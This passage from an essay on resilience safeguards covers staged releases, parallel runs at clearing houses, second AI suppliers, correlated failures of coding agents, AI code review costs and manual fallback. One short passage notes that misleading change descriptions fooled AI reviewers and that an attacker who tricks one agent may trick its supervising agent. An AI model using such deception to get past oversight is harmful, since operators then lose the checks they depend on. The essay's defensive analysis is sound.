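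The trial site should be busy and have typical equipment, because a quiet clinic may never trigger the fault. Patients at the trial site also take a risk on everyone else's behalf. A one-day trial is often too short. Microsoft rolled out its July fix over several weeks, yet the defect stayed hidden for months. A health system that runs all its hospitals on a single copy of Epic may not be able to stage a release by site.

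The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is strong evidence for releasing updates in stages. The company sent a faulty update for its security software to customers everywhere at once, and the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for such updates afterwards.

Staging also makes a rollback smaller, but the rollback can still fail, for example if the new version has stored records in a format the old version can't read. Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention works against irreversible harm. That is right for a patient who has already received the wrong drug, but it understates the value of staging, which would have kept the fault away from patients at the other 19 sites.

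### Why a clearing house needs a parallel run

A clearing house can't try new netting software on 5% of its members, because each member's bill depends on trades with the others. If a faulty new version charged member A $100 million while the old version paid members B and C $10 million each, the clearing house would be left holding $80 million that belonged to A. The clearing house can still introduce some changes in stages, for example by moving one type of security first if no member nets it against other types.

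For the rest, the clearing house can run both versions side by side, as DTCC could with its old and new netting systems. Only the old version moves money, so the new one can't harm any member during the trial. This catches faults from any source, including an attacker, if the trades that trigger them come up while both versions are running.

If a fault appears on one trading day in 50, a 20-day run has a 33% chance of catching it (1 − 0.98^20). Replaying 250 past days through both versions raises that to more than 99%, as long as the fault's trigger occurred just as often on those days. Replay is quick, but it can't include a situation that has never happened.

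The clearing house pays for two systems and for people to compare their results, and the people may cost more. If a release deliberately changes 500 results a day, somebody has to find any unwanted change among them, so it helps to make few deliberate changes at a time. An urgent security patch may leave time only for an overnight replay.

### A second AI supplier

An operator that regularly uses a second supplier's agent can switch if the first supplier raises its prices or withdraws a model. The operator has to pay for two contracts and test its tools with both agents. If it sends, say, a tenth of its work to the second supplier, its staff will know whether a switch would work.

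A second supplier gives much less protection against shared mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defense program, and their versions often failed on the same inputs. The new study used coding agents running models from several companies. The researchers ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases. On 429 cases, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

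Combining programs still reduced failures. When the researchers grouped them in threes and took the majority answer, the average fell from 387 to 131 failures per million tests. About 68% of the groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed less than once per million tests (3 × 0.000387²), so shared mistakes account for nearly all the remaining failures.

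*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on 224 contest-style problems. Combining five programs raised the share of completely correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement the operator would have got if the programs had failed independently. If the programs had all come from one model, the operator would have got less than 30% of that improvement.

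Many of the shared failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Buying a second model is therefore a poor remedy for a vague request such as the 16:00 payment rule, and clarifying the rule would cost less.

### Is more AI checking a remedy or a deeper dependence?

Monperrus proposes having several agents, perhaps based on different models, review each change and requiring them to agree. The missile-defense experiment, which he worked on, is a good reason not to assume that such agents would miss different problems.

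Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that mixing models adds little. These are averages for GPT-5.6 Sol, counting bugs named in a review's first five findings:

| Method | Known bugs found | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary review | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| One review, with a request for more thorough findings | 62.7% | $1.59 |
| Three reviews by the same model, combined | 60.8% | $6.31 |
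| Three reviews by different models, combined | 59.8% | $6.24 |

One model with better instructions found more bugs than three models did, at about a quarter of the price. Misleading descriptions of a change also sometimes fooled AI reviewers. Vyskočil and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker who can trick one agent may be able to trick the agent supervising it.

Even so, an operator would be foolish to refuse a reviewer that finds most known bugs for a few dollars. AI checking helps when the operator adds it to the tests and people it already has, but an operator that removes them because the AI is doing well becomes dependent on it. The operator can test for this dependence by switching the AI reviewer off for a week and seeing whether the team can still release an urgent patch with confidence.

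### Rebuilding and running without the usual technology

As a last safeguard, in case the others fail, the operator needs to be able to restore its system on clean machines, repair the code without an agent, and keep serving people in the meantime.

Maersk recovered from the NotPetya cyberattack partly through luck. The attack wiped the servers that controlled who could log in to the company's network, except for one in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. An operator can get the same protection deliberately by keeping a disconnected copy of its code, settings and data, and by practicing restoring from it, since an untested copy may be incomplete.

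A hospital can work by hand for a while. If doctors enter 200 drug orders an hour and staff can handle 60 on paper, 840 orders will be waiting after six hours, so the hospital needs to decide in advance which ones go first. A clearing house can't net a day's share trades by hand, so it depends far more than a hospital does on rebuilding its system quickly.

Bulda and Degtiarenko repeat a warning from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance about "collective forgetting", in which an institution automates a process until nobody can carry it out manually in a crisis. Practice should help, and might not reduce output much. If an agent doubles a programmer's output, working without it a tenth of the time lowers her total by only 5% (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, instead of 2). Nobody has shown that a tenth is enough to keep the skill.

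An operator can also keep an open-weight model on its own machines in case a supplier withdraws, and Vyskočil and colleagues think users should preserve that ability.

### Who should pay for spare capacity?

Suppose spare machines and staff would cost a clearing house $2 million a year, but would save it $1.5 million in expected losses and save other firms $3 million. The total benefit is more than twice the cost, but a clearing house that counts only its own losses won't pay for them. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that firms that can spread failures to one another spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall grows with the damage a firm can spread. They see this as a case for regulation.

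Paying for these measures is fairly easy for DTCC, because the firms that would suffer from an outage also own it and can share the bill. Banks have done something similar through Sheltered Harbor, an industry group whose members store protected copies of customers' account data in a common format.

Deciding who should pay is harder for hospitals, because when one closes its emergency department, its neighbors take the ambulances but don't help pay for its backups. Making each hospital pay for its own backups gives it a reason to choose reliable vendors, but small hospitals may not be able to afford them. Public money would fix that but could reward hospitals that neglected their systems. A reasonable compromise is for hospitals to pay for ordinary backups and practice, and for governments to fund regional spare capacity that no single hospital would buy. Vendors and AI suppliers could help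 by offering longer notice periods and assisting customers who switch, although customers would probably pay for some of this through higher prices.

### Which safeguard blocks which route

| Safeguard | What it blocks best | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second qualified person | A manager, attacker or agent acting alone | Hasty approvals; the code of outside vendors | Skilled reviewers' time |
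| Narrow, expiring permissions | Direct action by an agent or by an attacker using it | Faults inside an ordinary pull request | Set-up and interrupted work |
| Signed records | Changes with no owner, if a gate checks the records | False or incomplete statements | Storing and protecting logs |
| Independent tests and proofs | Unwanted results from any source, including choices nobody made | Cases or rules that nobody wrote down | Staff who know the business; specialists for proofs |
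| Staged release with rollback | Visible faults from a vendor or an agent | Hidden faults; harm already done | Delayed security fixes |
| Parallel run | Unintended changes to results, whoever made them | Situations that don't come up in the run | Two systems, and people to compare them |
| Second AI supplier | Price rises and withdrawal by one supplier | Mistakes that models share; vague requests | A second contract and regular testing |
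| Rebuilding and running without AI | Dependence on a supplier; lasting damage from an attack | The first hours of an outage | Spare machines, staff and practice |
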